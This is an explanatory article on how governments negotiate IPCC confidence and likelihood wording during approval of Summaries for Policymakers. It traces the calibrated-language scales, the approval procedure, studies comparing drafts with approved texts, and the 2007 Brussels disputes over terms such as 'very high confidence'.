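# How governments negotiate confidence wording when they approve expert findings

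## How confidence terms are assigned and how governments approve a summary

Many official reports use graded terms to say how likely an outcome is ("very likely") or how confident the experts are in a statement ("high confidence"). Some of these reports cannot be released until governments, or several agencies of one government, agree on the wording, including the graded terms. The best-known example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which governments set up in 1988 to assess research on climate change. Scientists write its reports, and government representatives then agree on the short Summary for Policymakers sentence by sentence before its release.

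Suppose the scientists' draft states with "very high confidence" that warming is already affecting natural systems around the world. One government's delegation wants a weaker term, much as happened in Brussels in April 2007, but the scientists think the evidence supports the term they chose. The meeting works towards a text that nobody objects to, without voting on the sentence. This raises the question of whether the final term reflects the evidence or what the parties could agree on. The same question would arise if states had to approve a finding that someone had crossed an agreed limit on artificial intelligence.

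### The two scales

IPCC authors choose their terms from a fixed vocabulary called calibrated language, in which each term stands for a defined degree of certainty. The *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) contains the current definitions, with one scale for confidence and another for likelihood. Lead authors are the experts who write the report and later answer to governments for its text.

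Confidence describes how well the research supports a statement. Each chapter's writing team rates the evidence as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency, and rates the agreement as low, medium or high. Evidence is robust when several independent lines of good research support the same conclusion. The two ratings form a grid of nine cells, and confidence rises from limited evidence with low agreement to robust evidence with high agreement. The team then picks one of five terms: very low, low, medium, high or very high confidence.

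Mastrandrea and colleagues write that findings with the same ratings for evidence and agreement can be given different confidence levels. They require only that confidence increase with more evidence and more agreement. Where evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors should report those two ratings without a confidence term. "Low" and "very low" confidence are reserved for matters of major concern, and authors have to explain why they are presenting such a finding.

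This slack matters in a negotiation because the guidance may allow the change when a delegation asks for "high" instead of "very high". The authors can reply with a "traceable account", a passage in the chapter that explains how they weighed the evidence and arrived at the term.

Likelihood is a probability. Authors can base it on statistics, on model runs or on a structured survey of expert opinion.

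| Likelihood term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely* | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not* | more than 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely* | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

*Authors used the starred terms now and then in the 2007 reports, and may still use them where they fit.

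Someone who has examined a fair coin can have very high confidence that the chance of heads is 50%. The 50% is the likelihood of an outcome on the next toss, and the confidence term describes how well the coin is understood. IPCC reports usually do not show the two together, because authors should give a likelihood only when their confidence is high or very high, and may then omit the confidence term. When they can give only the direction or order of magnitude of a change, they assign a confidence term where possible. If even the direction is unclear, they report only the evidence and agreement, without a confidence term.

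The likelihood ranges overlap. "Likely" covers 66–100% and "very likely" covers 90–100%, so everything that is very likely is also likely. If the authors put the probability at 95% and the meeting settles on "likely", the sentence is still true, though it gives readers less information and some will take it to mean about 70%. If the authors put the probability at 80%, settling on "very likely" would make the sentence false. Requiring the summary to match the full report therefore does more to prevent the meeting from strengthening a likelihood term than from weakening it. Authors can object to a weaker term because Mastrandrea and colleagues ask for the language that "conveys the most information to the reader". But that is a standard of good drafting, and a delegation can fall short of it without getting a fact wrong.

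A missing term is even harder to interpret. Authors may state a finding as fact, with no qualifier, when the evidence is overwhelming. But delegations may also have removed the term because they disagreed about it, and readers can't tell which happened from the summary alone.

A delegation can also change what a confidence term means without changing the term itself, by asking for a vaguer claim and letting the authors keep "high confidence". Vaguer claims are easier to defend. For example, "many species" is safer than "most species", and "affected" is safer than "harmed". Mastrandrea and colleagues warn authors against findings so general that they lose their substance, and the guidance for the 2007 reports warned against trivialising a statement to raise its confidence. Both warnings are addressed to authors rather than delegations.

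### How confidence lost its numbers

The scales took about twenty years to reach this form. Of the IPCC's three working groups, Working Group I covers the physical science of climate change, II its effects, and III ways to limit it. O'Reilly (2022) traces the history of the scales in *Uncertainty*, a chapter of a book on the panel. In the first report, only Working Group I used uncertainty language, mostly probabilities. Working Group II added qualitative confidence statements in the second. A guidance paper for the third report was the first attempt at a common standard, but Working Group III did not adopt it.

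For the 2007 reports the IPCC (2005) issued guidance in which each confidence term had a number:

| Confidence term | Chance of being correct, 2005 guidance | 2010 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | At least 9 out of 10 | No number |
| High | About 8 out of 10 | No number |
| Medium | About 5 out of 10 | No number |
| Low | About 2 out of 10 | No number |
| Very low | Less than 1 out of 10 | No number |

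Working Group II printed this scale in its 2007 report. The IPCC's *Communication of uncertainty in the Working Group II Fourth Assessment* explains that the authors assigned the levels using their reading of the literature and their expert judgement. A delegation that wanted to change "very high" confidence to "high" in 2007 was therefore asking to lower a finding's stated chance of being correct from at least 9 in 10 to about 8 in 10. Unlike "likely", which also covers anything "very likely", "high" does not cover findings that qualify as "very high". A statement with a 97% chance of being correct does not have "about" an 80% chance, so under the 2005 definitions the weaker term would have misreported the authors' judgement.

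One drawback of the numbers was that "very high confidence" and "very likely" both came to mean roughly 90% or more, though they were supposed to measure different things. The working groups also expressed uncertainty differently. According to the IPCC's *Annex A* (2010), in which the groups' co-chairs compare the old and new guidance, Working Group I mainly used likelihood, Working Group II mixed likelihood with confidence, and Working Group III used only the ratings of evidence and agreement.

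In 2010 the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of science academies, reviewed the IPCC's procedures. It recommended that authors not use the confidence scale to assign subjective probabilities to poorly defined outcomes. The co-chairs responded by removing the numbers from the confidence scale, while the likelihood scale kept its percentages. Mastrandrea and colleagues kept the five confidence terms and added that nobody should interpret confidence as a probability.

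"High confidence" therefore does not mean the same thing in a 2007 summary as in a later one. For changes made since 2010, researchers can show that a meeting raised or lowered a confidence term, but not by how many percentage points. Governments probably also find it easier to give way on a term when nobody can calculate the size of the concession.

### Approval, step by step

Governments are involved long before the final meeting. They agree on the report's outline, and they comment in writing on the second full draft and on the first draft of the summary. The working group's co-chairs, who are responsible for drafting the summary, then revise it, and governments receive it again for a last round of written comments. This round was already the practice when the IPCC (2011) wrote it into the rules at a session in Kampala.

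*Governmental Approval* (De Pryck, 2022) describes how authors and members of the Bureau, the panel's elected officers, use the written comments to work out which sentences will be controversial and whether the reasoning behind each is solid enough to defend. Some sentences may be cut at this stage, while the authors decide to defend others.

The summary then goes to the plenary, the meeting of all delegations, which usually takes a week, or two weeks when held online. Delegates sit in alphabetical order by country, the authors and Bureau members sit on a podium, and edits to the draft appear as tracked changes. For each sentence, delegations may ask for explanations or propose other wording, and the authors reply, agree, or suggest wording that fits the report better. De Pryck judges that most government comments make the summary clearer. Much of the discussion has nothing to do with national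 interest. A sentence passes when nobody asks to speak any more, so consensus does not require every delegation to like the text.

If delegations can't agree on a sentence, the chair can send it to a contact group or a huddle, depending mainly on how many delegations disagree. A contact group is a formal side meeting of the disagreeing delegations, led by two government delegates, one from a developed and one from a developing country, who must stay neutral. It may last for days, and there are more such groups towards the end of the week. A huddle is an informal conversation at the back of the hall or in the corridor. In 2011 an IPCC task group discussed whether the rules should require contact groups to start promptly. Its members agreed that prompt starts were important but saw them as a matter of good chairing, so the chairs kept control of the timing. The plenary must still accept any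 text that a contact group or huddle produces.

In its governing principles, the IPCC (2013) requires its bodies to use "all best endeavours to reach consensus". If a body judges consensus impossible, it explains the differing views instead of voting on the report. If someone asks, it also records those views, putting differences about science in the scientific document and differences about policy or procedure in the report of the session.

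On paper, then, a single delegation cannot stop a sentence. The others could declare consensus impossible, keep "very high confidence" and record the objection. The principles do not spell out how a body arrives at that judgement when one of its own members disputes it, and the practice that De Pryck describes is more accommodating. Applied to the disputed term, it offers these ways out:

- A footnote in the summary states the diverging view. The authors' term stays, and every reader can see who disagreed or at least that somebody did. Governments dislike having their names there.
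- The delegation puts its reservation in the minutes of the session. The term stays, and few readers of the summary will ever see the objection.
- The delegations agree to delete the contested passage. The reader sees neither the term nor the dispute.

Deletion leaves the least information and frustrates authors the most, but it is also the quickest way to settle a sentence at the end of a long week. Like any other change, it needs consensus, so delegations that support the authors must accept it.

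### Approving the summary and accepting the full report

Only the summary goes through approval, which the IPCC's procedures (2013) define as "detailed, line by line discussion and agreement". The underlying report, which runs to many chapters, goes through a lighter step called acceptance, in which governments consider it comprehensive, objective and balanced without discussing it line by line. The cover of an accepted report must state that governments have not approved it in detail. In an intermediate step called adoption, governments go section by section through the longer part of a Synthesis Report, the volume that combines the working groups' findings.

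After the working group approves a summary, the full Panel must accept it before it becomes an IPCC report. The Panel can note substantial disagreements but cannot change the text, because every government already had the chance to take part in the working group's meeting.

A reader who doubts a confidence term in the summary can look it up in the relevant chapter. Delegations did not edit that chapter, and it contains the authors' own judgement and their account of how they reached it. Under the procedures, approval of the summary signifies that it is consistent with the factual material in the full report.

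Less well known is that chapters can also be changed to match the summary. After acceptance, authors may still change the chapters where this is necessary "to ensure consistency with the Summary for Policymakers", and they must list the changes in writing. Such changes are more common in the Synthesis Report, because the Panel first provisionally approves the summary and the authors then change the longer text where it needs to conform. None of this entitles a delegation to rewrite a chapter's assessment, and a confidence term lowered in the summary need not be lowered in the chapter. But because chapters can change after acceptance, the drafts from before the session, which the IPCC publishes along with the review comments, are a safer record of what the authors thought before the meeting.

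### Who decides the term

The steps so far do not settle whether governments can negotiate a confidence term as they can a verb or an example. The general part of the IPCC procedures makes authors responsible for using calibrated language, which they should base mainly on the strength of the evidence and the level of agreement in the literature. Lead authors are also responsible for the content of the chapters. Under the section on the summary, the co-chairs draft it, governments approve it, and the coordinating lead authors, who head the chapters, "should be consulted" so that it stays fully consistent with the main report. Consultation does not give them a veto, and no clause in the section reserves confidence or likelihood terms to the authors.

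The guidance on uncertainty supports the authors more strongly, though indirectly. Mastrandrea and colleagues define a confidence level as a synthesis of "the author teams' judgments". By that definition, a term that delegations chose against the authors' view is a misuse of the word. However, the guidance has a lower standing than the rules. The IPCC classes it as supporting material, which governments neither approve nor accept, although the Panel did urge authors to apply the 2010 note. The note also covers only the work of author teams. It advises teams on how to avoid drifting into a shared and overconfident view, for instance by having members write down their own estimates before they talk, but does not cover what should happen to a term when a government disputes it.

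Even so, the flat claim that delegates cannot change these terms has circulated since the 2007 reports. It goes back to Scientific American's *The IPCC Assessment Process*, a short explanation of how the panel works, which states that changes to the summary "cannot change the authors' assessment of likelihoods or confidence levels". Its example is the 2007 sentence that most of the warming since the mid-twentieth century is "very likely" due to the rise in greenhouse gases from human activity. According to the article, governments could not have strengthened or weakened "very likely" because it was the authors' final view.

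The explanation has no byline or date. It was probably a box beside *The Physical Science Behind Climate Change* (Collins, Colman and colleagues, 2007) in Scientific American. It refers to "this article" and mentions only Working Group I, and the article discusses the same "very likely" finding. If so, the statement comes from insiders. All five authors took part in Working Group I, and one of them, Martin Manning, directed its support unit. But they were also defending a report they had helped produce, and their experience was with a different working group from the one that met in Brussels.

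The statement may well describe what Working Group I's authors would accept, but nothing in the 2013 procedures supports it as a description of a written rule. Those procedures are later than the version in force in 2007, so they cannot prove that no such rule existed then. Still, it would be odd for the IPCC to have dropped so important a protection during six years of reforms that mostly tightened its treatment of uncertainty. More likely, the authors inferred the protection from the requirement of consistency. That inference is sound when a term is raised, weaker when a likelihood term is lowered, because the likelihood ranges overlap, and very weak when a term is removed.

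In practice, the authors' presence protects the confidence term. De Pryck observes that the meeting cannot, in general, change a statement without the authors' consent unless the IPCC is willing to face severe criticism, but adds that authors are strongly encouraged to compromise. So the authors have something close to a veto, but each use takes hours and goodwill that they may need for the next sentence.

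### Rules for the seventh assessment cycle

The IPCC is preparing its seventh set of reports, and its approval procedure looks much the same as before. Its fact sheet, revised in January 2024, still describes approval, adoption and acceptance in the same way and refers readers to the 2013 procedures. According to the fact sheet, the authors' participation keeps changes to the summary consistent with the report and scientifically robust. This safeguard again depends on the authors being present, and graded terms have no separate protection.

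ENSSER (2025), a European network of scientists, has posted slides from a 2025 meeting in Athens that present the principle on consensus as current. The slides also repeat the lead authors' duty to record scientifically valid views that cannot be reconciled with the consensus. The sixth reports still used the scales in the 2010 guidance note. The 2024 fact sheet does not cover calibrated language, so it does not show whether authors in the seventh cycle will use the same definitions.

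### Intelligence estimates and AI breach findings

A National Intelligence Estimate is the most authoritative written judgment of the US intelligence agencies on a question, such as whether another country is building a nuclear weapon. It too uses graded terms for probability and confidence. Agencies of one government must agree on the draft, which they review together in a process called coordination. An agency that disagrees can have its dissent printed in the text.

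An AI red line is an agreed ban on a particular behaviour or use of artificial intelligence. A breach finding would be a formal statement, made with some degree of certainty, that a party has crossed such a line. Like an IPCC finding, it would rest on technical evidence that experts have to grade. But it would also be an accusation, and if states had to approve it, the accused state or its allies could be among those that had to agree.

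## What comparing drafts with approved texts shows

One way to see how approval affects graded terms is to compare the draft that governments receive with the text they approve. Mach, Freeman and colleagues (2016) did this in *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* for the eight summaries of the fourth and fifth assessments, published between 2007 and 2014. Their study predates the reports of 2021–2023.

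All eight summaries grew during review and approval, by between 17% (the 2007 summary on impacts) and 53% (the 2007 summary on mitigation). The average summary in the fifth assessment grew from about 8,300 words to about 10,500. Word counts don't show whether the added words are examples, explanations or caveats.

### Changes before and during the meeting

To find out why changes were made, Mach and colleagues examined one summary in detail, Working Group II's 2014 text on impacts. They found 886 revisions, counting a rewritten sentence more than once if its parts changed for different reasons. Authors had made 598 of these (about two-thirds), in full or in part, before the plenary, when they revised the draft after reading governments' written comments. The other 288 came during the plenary.

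Mach and colleagues then assigned each revision up to two purposes from a list of eleven. Before the meeting, authors revised mostly for clarity, scientific rigor and explanation. In the plenary, a larger share of the changes made the text more relevant to policy or filled out its examples. The purpose most relevant to graded terms is "degree of qualification", which presumably covers confidence and likelihood terms as well as ordinary hedges such as "may".

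| | Authors, before the plenary | During the plenary |
|---|---|---|
| Revisions | 598 | 288 |
| Purposes (two per revision) | 1,196 | 576 |
| "Degree of qualification" | 55 (5% of purposes) | 34 (6% of purposes) |
| As a share of revisions | about 9% | about 12% |

Changes to the strength of a claim made up a slightly larger share of the plenary's changes than of the authors' own, but the difference is small enough that it could be due to chance. The plenary's share should have been much larger if delegations had spent the week bargaining over how certain each finding should sound.

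That is only partly reassuring, because Mach and colleagues did not record whether each change strengthened or weakened a claim. All 34 plenary changes could have gone in the same direction. The count also treats a new "may" in a table the same as a lower confidence term in a headline. The study comes with a file listing every revision, so another researcher could sort the 89 changes in this category by direction.

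The coders were also insiders. Mach assigned the purposes and checked them in a second pass, and Freeman then queried the assignments until the two agreed. Mach had helped edit the report whose summary they were coding, as had two of the paper's other authors, Field and Mastrandrea, who also co-wrote the 2010 guidance on calibrated language. Some inside knowledge was unavoidable, since tracked changes don't show why they were made. But people who defended a text in the plenary are likely to remember the changes they accepted as improvements. If a delegation pushed for "high" to be changed to "medium" and the report's authors came to think "medium" was more accurate, the change could be coded as "scientific rigor".

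The 2014 impacts summary was not one of the difficult ones. Mach and colleagues calculated how many words were deleted for every word added in each of the eight summaries. The ratio was 0.12 for the 2014 impacts summary, 0.47 for the 2007 impacts summary, 0.33 for the 2014 mitigation summary, and below 0.2 for the rest. Participants and observers had described the plenaries for the two summaries with the highest ratios as especially tense. Qualification may well have accounted for a larger share of the changes in those two summaries, but the team did not code those changes by purpose.

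### What disappeared in 2014

Approval meetings sometimes cut material they cannot agree on. The 2014 mitigation summary lost three figures and ten figure panels that showed greenhouse gas emissions with countries grouped by region or income, and its section on international cooperation shrank from 677 words to 233. The Synthesis Report later that year lost a 156-word box of findings relevant to Article 2 of the UN climate convention, which concerns "dangerous" human interference with the climate.

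Deleting a finding also removes its confidence term, so a search for changed terms would miss the deletion. Still, the 2014 cuts are weak evidence of bargaining over confidence, because delegations can object to a finding even when it is certain. Shortly before the Paris negotiations, they seem to have objected to how the emissions figures sorted countries rather than to how sure the authors were of the figures.

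Whether text was lost depended on more than its subject. The box on Article 2 in Working Group II's own 2014 summary survived long discussion and grew from 445 words to 593. Mach and colleagues think the way the chairs ran each session contributed to the difference.

In most of the cases examined, sensitive material got longer. In the IPCC's 2013 summary on physical science, the passage on cumulative emissions grew from 145 words to 275. This finding underlies the "carbon budget", the total amount of carbon dioxide people can emit before warming passes a given level. According to *Changing climate change*, a study of how this idea entered the IPCC's work, China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed the reference to cumulative emissions, and it was reportedly the last part of the summary to pass. The summary's authors had heard rumours of the opposition and had prepared for it. The three countries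 did not get the finding removed, though the longer text may well contain qualifications that the draft did not.

### "Very likely" becomes "projected to"

The 2007 summary on impacts, which was cut the most for its length, also drew a specific complaint about graded terms. DeSmogBlog's *Taking the Heat out of Global Warming* (2007) is a table comparing a leaked draft with the text that governments approved in Brussels that April. DeSmogBlog is a campaigning website set up to counter attempts to play down global warming, and the climate activist John Lefebvre supported it financially. Its researchers concluded that where scientists had written "very likely", politicians had insisted on "projected to".

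Both texts are now public, so the claim can be checked. The draft is the *Summary for Policymakers* by Adger, Aggarwal and colleagues that governments received for their last round of written comments. The approved text is the version by Adger, Aggarwal and colleagues (2007) dated 6 April. In both, each statement about future impacts ends with one to three asterisks for medium, high or very high confidence. DeSmogBlog left the asterisks out of its table, and they change the picture considerably:

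| Finding | Draft | Approved text | Confidence, draft and approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water stored in glaciers and snow | "very likely to decline" | "projected to decline" | High, high |
| Coasts and increasing risks | "very likely to be exposed" | "projected to be exposed" | Very high, very high |
| Snowpack in western North America | "very likely to cause" a decrease | "projected to cause" a decrease | Very high, very high |
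| Flooding from Himalayan glacier melt | "virtually certain to increase" | "projected to increase" | High, medium |

DeSmogBlog was right about the wording. In the draft's paragraphs on sectors and regions, "very likely" appears twelve times. Eleven became "projected to", and the twelfth disappeared when the sentence around it changed. "Projected to" is not on either IPCC scale. It means that a result comes from models or scenarios, and it gives no probability. According to a footnote in an earlier draft, the IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* (2006), words such as "likely" expressed the likelihood of an outcome "with precision". The approved paragraphs had lost much of that precision.

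But the confidence ratings mostly stayed. All eleven statements that switched to "projected to" kept their draft ratings, and the twelfth went up from high to very high. The ratings still had numbers attached in 2007, so the statement on coasts lost "more than 90%" but kept "at least a 9 out of 10 chance of being correct". The loss was larger for glaciers and snow, where only "about an 8 out of 10 chance" remained. The draft had given both kinds of figure for the same sentence, and it isn't obvious how a policymaker should have combined them.

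The ratings also reached readers outside the meeting. In a release that month, the US Climate Change Science Program reprinted the approved finding on North American coastal communities and spelled out its asterisks as "[very high confidence]".

The approved text dropped likelihood terms from predicted benefits of climate change as well as from predicted harms, which suggests that the aim was not to make climate change look less harmful. Crop yields at higher latitudes were "likely to increase" in the draft and "projected to increase slightly" in the approved text, and soybean yields in temperate South America also went from "likely" to "projected". One plausible explanation is that somebody decided to use a single scale for these paragraphs instead of two.

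Some sentences also gained numbers when they lost the likelihood term. In the draft, river runoff was "very likely" to increase at higher latitudes and decrease in many drier regions, while the approved text gives projected increases of 10–40% and decreases of 10–30%. A general statement about growing water shortages in Africa became a projection that 75 to 250 million people there would face more water stress by 2020. DeSmogBlog's table includes neither pair. It also compares a draft sentence about water in Australia with an approved sentence about water in Asia, which makes the Australian finding seem to have been dropped, although the approved text kept it and dated it to 2030.

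One term in these paragraphs became stronger. The draft described extreme rainfall as "likely" to become more frequent, and the approved text changed this to "very likely". The draft's table of extreme weather already used "very likely", from Working Group I's findings, so the change made the sentence consistent with the evidence.

### Missing terms in the headlines

The headline sentences lost more of their confidence terms than the paragraphs below them. In the draft, seven headlines on observed and future impacts had a bracketed confidence term, and none of those terms is in the approved text. One headline disappeared along with its whole section, which listed the systems and regions that the authors expected climate change to affect most.

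The best-known case is the sentence about natural systems, whose confidence term delegations disputed in Brussels. The draft stated with very high confidence that many natural systems "on all continents and in some oceans" were being affected. The approved sentence is broader, citing observational evidence from "all continents and most oceans", but has no confidence term. The final government draft of the Synthesis Report's summary, the IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* (2007), repeats the approved sentence without a rating.

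Another headline changed from the confidence scale to the likelihood scale. The draft expressed high confidence that human-caused warming had already had a discernible influence on many physical and biological systems. In the approved headline, this influence is "likely". Under the 2007 definitions, that changed the stated probability from about 8 in 10 to anything above 66%. A few paragraphs later, the approved summary still has "high confidence" for nearly the same claim.

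### Changing the claim instead of the term

In other sentences, the graded term stayed but the claim attached to it became weaker. In the draft, 20–30% of species were "likely" to be at "high risk of irreversible extinction" if warming passed a certain level. The approved sentence keeps "likely" and medium confidence, but it changes the risk from "high" to "increased", drops "irreversible", and applies the percentage only to the plants and animals that researchers have assessed so far.

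The wording on extreme weather is an even clearer example. Its impacts were "very likely to increase" in the draft but are "very likely to change" in the approved text. Anyone who compared only the graded terms would miss the difference, because "very likely" appears in both.

When a finding's confidence rating changed between the draft and the approved text, the claim usually changed too. The finding on Himalayan glaciers went from high to medium confidence, but it also gained a time frame of two to three decades and a further prediction about falling river flows. A finding on crops in Asia fell from high to medium when percentages replaced a general statement about declining yields. A finding on African lakes rose from medium to high when the wording changed from "important impacts" on food supplies to supplies being "negatively affected". The finding on North American coasts rose to very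 high when its prediction of larger losses became conditional on stronger tropical storms.

These changes make sense given the evidence, since vaguer claims are easier to defend. They could also reflect a reasonable compromise in which a delegation wanted a milder sentence and the authors insisted that the confidence rating fit the final wording. The draft and the approved text don't show which happened.

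### Who made the changes

DeSmogBlog's comparison has a more basic flaw than its missing asterisks. Its researchers attributed the changes to politicians, but they compared the approved text with a draft that the authors revised again before the meeting. Either the authors in February or the plenary in April could have removed a "very likely" that appears in the draft but not in the approved text.

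Mach and colleagues could separate the two stages for the 2014 summary because they had the authors' revised draft, which delegations saw when the plenary opened. They do not report such a breakdown for 2007, and the two-thirds share from 2014 may not apply to the Brussels meeting, which was much more heated. They do say that the authors may have rewritten the 2007 summary heavily before the meeting, and that the unfamiliar text may have made the delegations harder to satisfy. If so, some of the changes that DeSmogBlog attributed to politicians were the authors' own and helped cause the quarrel.

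Even a complete set of drafts would not fully separate scientific changes from political ones, because authors may soften a sentence before the plenary when they expect a fight over it. Comparing drafts can show when the wording changed, but finding out why requires an account from someone who was there.

Chris Field, a lead author of the North American chapter and later a co-author of the study by Mach and colleagues, told DeSmogBlog that China and Saudi Arabia had tried to edit passages in which scientists had done their best to judge likelihoods. He called this "inappropriate and unjustified". His account is good evidence that delegations put pressure on likelihood judgements in Brussels, but it does not connect that pressure to any particular use of "projected to". Field also thought the final report was "true to the underlying science".

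### Comparing the summary with the chapters

Comparing an approved summary with its underlying chapters avoids the problem of drafts. Governments do not edit the chapters, so if they regularly push confidence down, the summary should sound less confident than the chapters do. Herrando-Pérez, Bradshaw and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Language Backs Conservatism in Climate-Change Assessments*, counted 3,191 graded terms in Working Group I's 2013 report. They studied how cautious the report sounds overall, but their counts allow this comparison.

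They ranked confidence terms from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high) and likelihood terms from 1 ("about as likely as not") to 6 ("virtually certain"). They gave "unlikely" terms the same rank as the matching "likely" ones:

| Part of the 2013 report | Who settles the wording | Mean confidence | Mean likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary for Policymakers | Governments and authors | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| Chapters' own summaries | Authors | 3.2 | 3.5 |
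| Main text of chapters | Authors | 3.1 | 3.5 |

The approved summary is, if anything, worded slightly more confidently than the chapters. The fairest comparison is with the chapters' own summaries, because there too the authors picked out their main findings, and the gap is only 0.1. This makes it unlikely that governments lowered most confidence terms by a full step in 2013. Herrando-Pérez and colleagues find the whole report cautious, but they attribute this to the IPCC's guidance, the complexity of the research and pressure on scientists from climate sceptics.

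These averages could still mask smaller effects. The summary has only 136 confidence terms, so governments could have lowered 27 of them by one step each and moved the mean by just 0.2. If the authors had chosen their best-supported findings for the summary, that choice could have offset such a drop. The counts also leave out findings that have no graded term, including any that lost one in the meeting. Only 10 of the 19 boxed statements that head the sections of the 2013 summary include a graded term, and some of the other nine may have lost theirs the way the 2007 headlines did.

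## What meeting records show about disputed confidence terms

Much of what outsiders know about IPCC approval meetings comes from documents such as the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 2–6 April 2007* (2007), which covers the meeting in Brussels. Writers for the Bulletin, a reporting service of the International Institute for Sustainable Development, follow the negotiations. They name the delegations, describe what each one asked for, and often give the authors' reply, which provides some of the information that a comparison of drafts leaves out.

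The meeting records are summaries rather than transcripts. They paraphrase the discussion, shorten long lists of countries to "and others", and seldom include the full draft sentence. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–19 March 2023* (2023) covers only the plenary and omits the contact groups and huddles where delegations settle many of the hardest sentences. The 2007 summary describes some contact groups in more detail, but it also has entries in which a sentence goes to informal consultations and returns with different wording.

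A paraphrase can also blur the disputed wording. The introduction to the Bulletin's 2007 summary describes 20–30% of plant and animal species as "likely to face extinction". The agreed text, which appears further down, describes them as "likely to be at increased risk of extinction", a much weaker claim. Where the Bulletin and an approved text differ, the approved text is the better guide to what the delegations agreed.

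Funding is another possible source of bias. The issue on the October 2018 session, by Mead, Cosbey and colleagues (2018), lists the European Union and Saudi Arabia as the Bulletin's sustaining donors. Both appear often in the disputes below, usually on opposite sides. The summaries describe both donors' objections in plain terms, and nothing in them suggests favorable treatment of either.

### "Very high confidence" in Brussels

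Working Group II met in Brussels with 366 participants, and nearly 50 lead authors attended to defend the text. In the draft, the disputed headline that regional climate changes were affecting many natural systems had very high confidence, which then meant at least a 9 in 10 chance of being correct.

China asked for "high confidence" instead, and Saudi Arabia supported the request. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, France, Austria, Belgium, the UK, the US, Germany, Canada and others opposed changing the level the lead authors had assessed. The UK then suggested switching scales and calling the impacts "very likely", which would have kept a figure of 90% or more in the sentence. China opposed this too.

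A contact group led by Belgium and Sudan also discussed the headline. The authors stood by their term. They said that several independent lines of evidence pointed to the same conclusion and that each deserved high confidence by itself, so together they justified more than high confidence. This reasoning holds as long as the lines are independent, since lines that share a flaw can all be wrong.

The sentence came back to the plenary early on Friday morning, after the meeting was due to end. The authors explained the scientific basis again. China replied that scientists in its own delegation disagreed, and Saudi Arabia still backed China. The authors then said that if the word "very" was removed, they wanted a footnote stating that they did not agree with the sentence and that their own confidence was very high. They said that no government had ever questioned sound and widely used methods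 in this way and so cast doubt on the authors' work. They asked the meeting to record a formal protest.

At the end of the meeting, the US, which had opposed the weaker term, suggested deleting the confidence level and keeping the rest of the sentence. Japan proposed a footnote giving the authors' view, and the authors strongly supported it. The final text has no confidence level and no footnote.

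The Bulletin does not mention anyone proposing to keep "very high confidence" and record the two countries' disagreement, as the IPCC's rules allowed. It also does not explain why Japan's footnote failed, even though the authors and at least one government wanted it. Participants may have settled both points in informal conversations.

Deletion was the only proposal that did not require either side to accept the other's number, and by then very little time was left. The delegations had not started on the section about responding to climate change until 10 pm on Thursday, and around midnight co-chair Martin Parry warned that they might not finish the summary. They finished at 10 am on Friday, and Parry closed the meeting that afternoon, 19 hours late.

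It also gave readers less information than China's proposal, which would have included a figure of about 8 in 10. Readers can take a sentence without a qualifier as fact, so China may have ended up with wording that sounds more certain than what it asked for.

China presented its objection as one about the evidence, and the authors answered it that way. But the Bulletin does not describe what the Chinese scientists thought was wrong with the authors' reasoning, so readers cannot judge from this account whether the objection was well founded.

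### Other disputed terms that week

Delegations challenged several other graded terms in Brussels, and some of those challenges are much easier to assess. The draft expressed very high confidence in a general statement about marine and freshwater life. China pointed out that two of the three examples under it had only high confidence and asked what justified the higher rating for the general statement. Australia said it was better to err on the conservative side than for the IPCC to seem to overstate its confidence. The delegations agreed on "high confidence".

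The authors rejected nearly the same argument for the headline on natural systems, where they held that several high-confidence findings could add up to very high confidence. The two cases may differ, because examples from different seas and lakes don't necessarily test the same claim and so need not reinforce one another. But the Bulletin doesn't record the authors defending the stronger term, and they may simply have found China's point convincing.

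On rivers and lakes, the US wanted the sentence to refer to "emerging evidence", while Austria, Norway and others wanted to keep "high confidence". The agreed text included both phrases. They are compatible because "emerging" suggests that the research is recent, and recent evidence can still be strong.

China also questioned a figure in the draft, which stated that more than 90% of some 29,000 series of observations were changing in the direction expected from warming. The authors explained how they had selected these from about 80,000 series in 577 studies, and the delegations added a footnote describing the selection. After further clarification, "more than 90%" became "more than 89%". The most likely explanation is that the draft figure was rounded up, rather than that delegations bargained it down, because it was a share of data series that anyone with the data could count and not a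 judgement of confidence.

Delegations argued longer over the finding on extinction, debating whether the species in the studies were representative and whether "extinction" meant global or local extinction. Russia expected the sentence to attract media attention and wanted nothing misleading in it. Saudi Arabia said the full report did not support the sentence, and many delegations were uneasy about the confidence level. A contact group kept "likely" but narrowed the claim to species "assessed so far", a change that fits well with the delegations' worry about representativeness.

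In another case, the US questioned a statement about how likely climate change was to impede the Millennium Development Goals, the UN's targets for reducing poverty by 2015. An author replied that some projections existed. Parry proposed replacing the likelihood with "could impede", and the delegations agreed. "Could" covers almost any probability, so readers can't tell from the new wording how likely the authors thought this was.

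The Bulletin also explains two changes that look suspicious in a comparison of the drafts. One removed a headline and the list of especially affected systems and regions below it. The US asked for the cut, with Saudi Arabia's support. The US delegate did not object to the substance, but said that the list repeated other parts of the summary and that there was too little time to discuss it. At least nine countries opposed the cut, and France complained that text was disappearing at the request of one or two delegations.

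The other change was to the finding about human influence on physical and biological systems, which went from "high confidence" in the draft to "likely" in the approved text. The Bulletin mentions no delegation asking for this, but it describes an author telling the plenary that the evidence showed such an influence was "likely". The weaker-looking term therefore probably came from the authors.

### Himalayan glaciers

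India objected to draft wording about Himalayan glaciers disappearing and wanted "recede" instead. Saudi Arabia questioned the confidence level, and India said it should be medium. The US pointed to an apparent inconsistency in the full report about the glaciers disappearing by 2030. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that, after informal consultations, the delegations agreed on "recede" and removed the mention of confidence.

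The approved text doesn't quite match that account. The draft gave the sentence on Himalayan glacier melt high confidence, but the approved version has the asterisk for medium confidence, the rating India had asked for. The delegations may have removed a written term from the sentence and left the rating at the end, or the writers may have misunderstood the deal.

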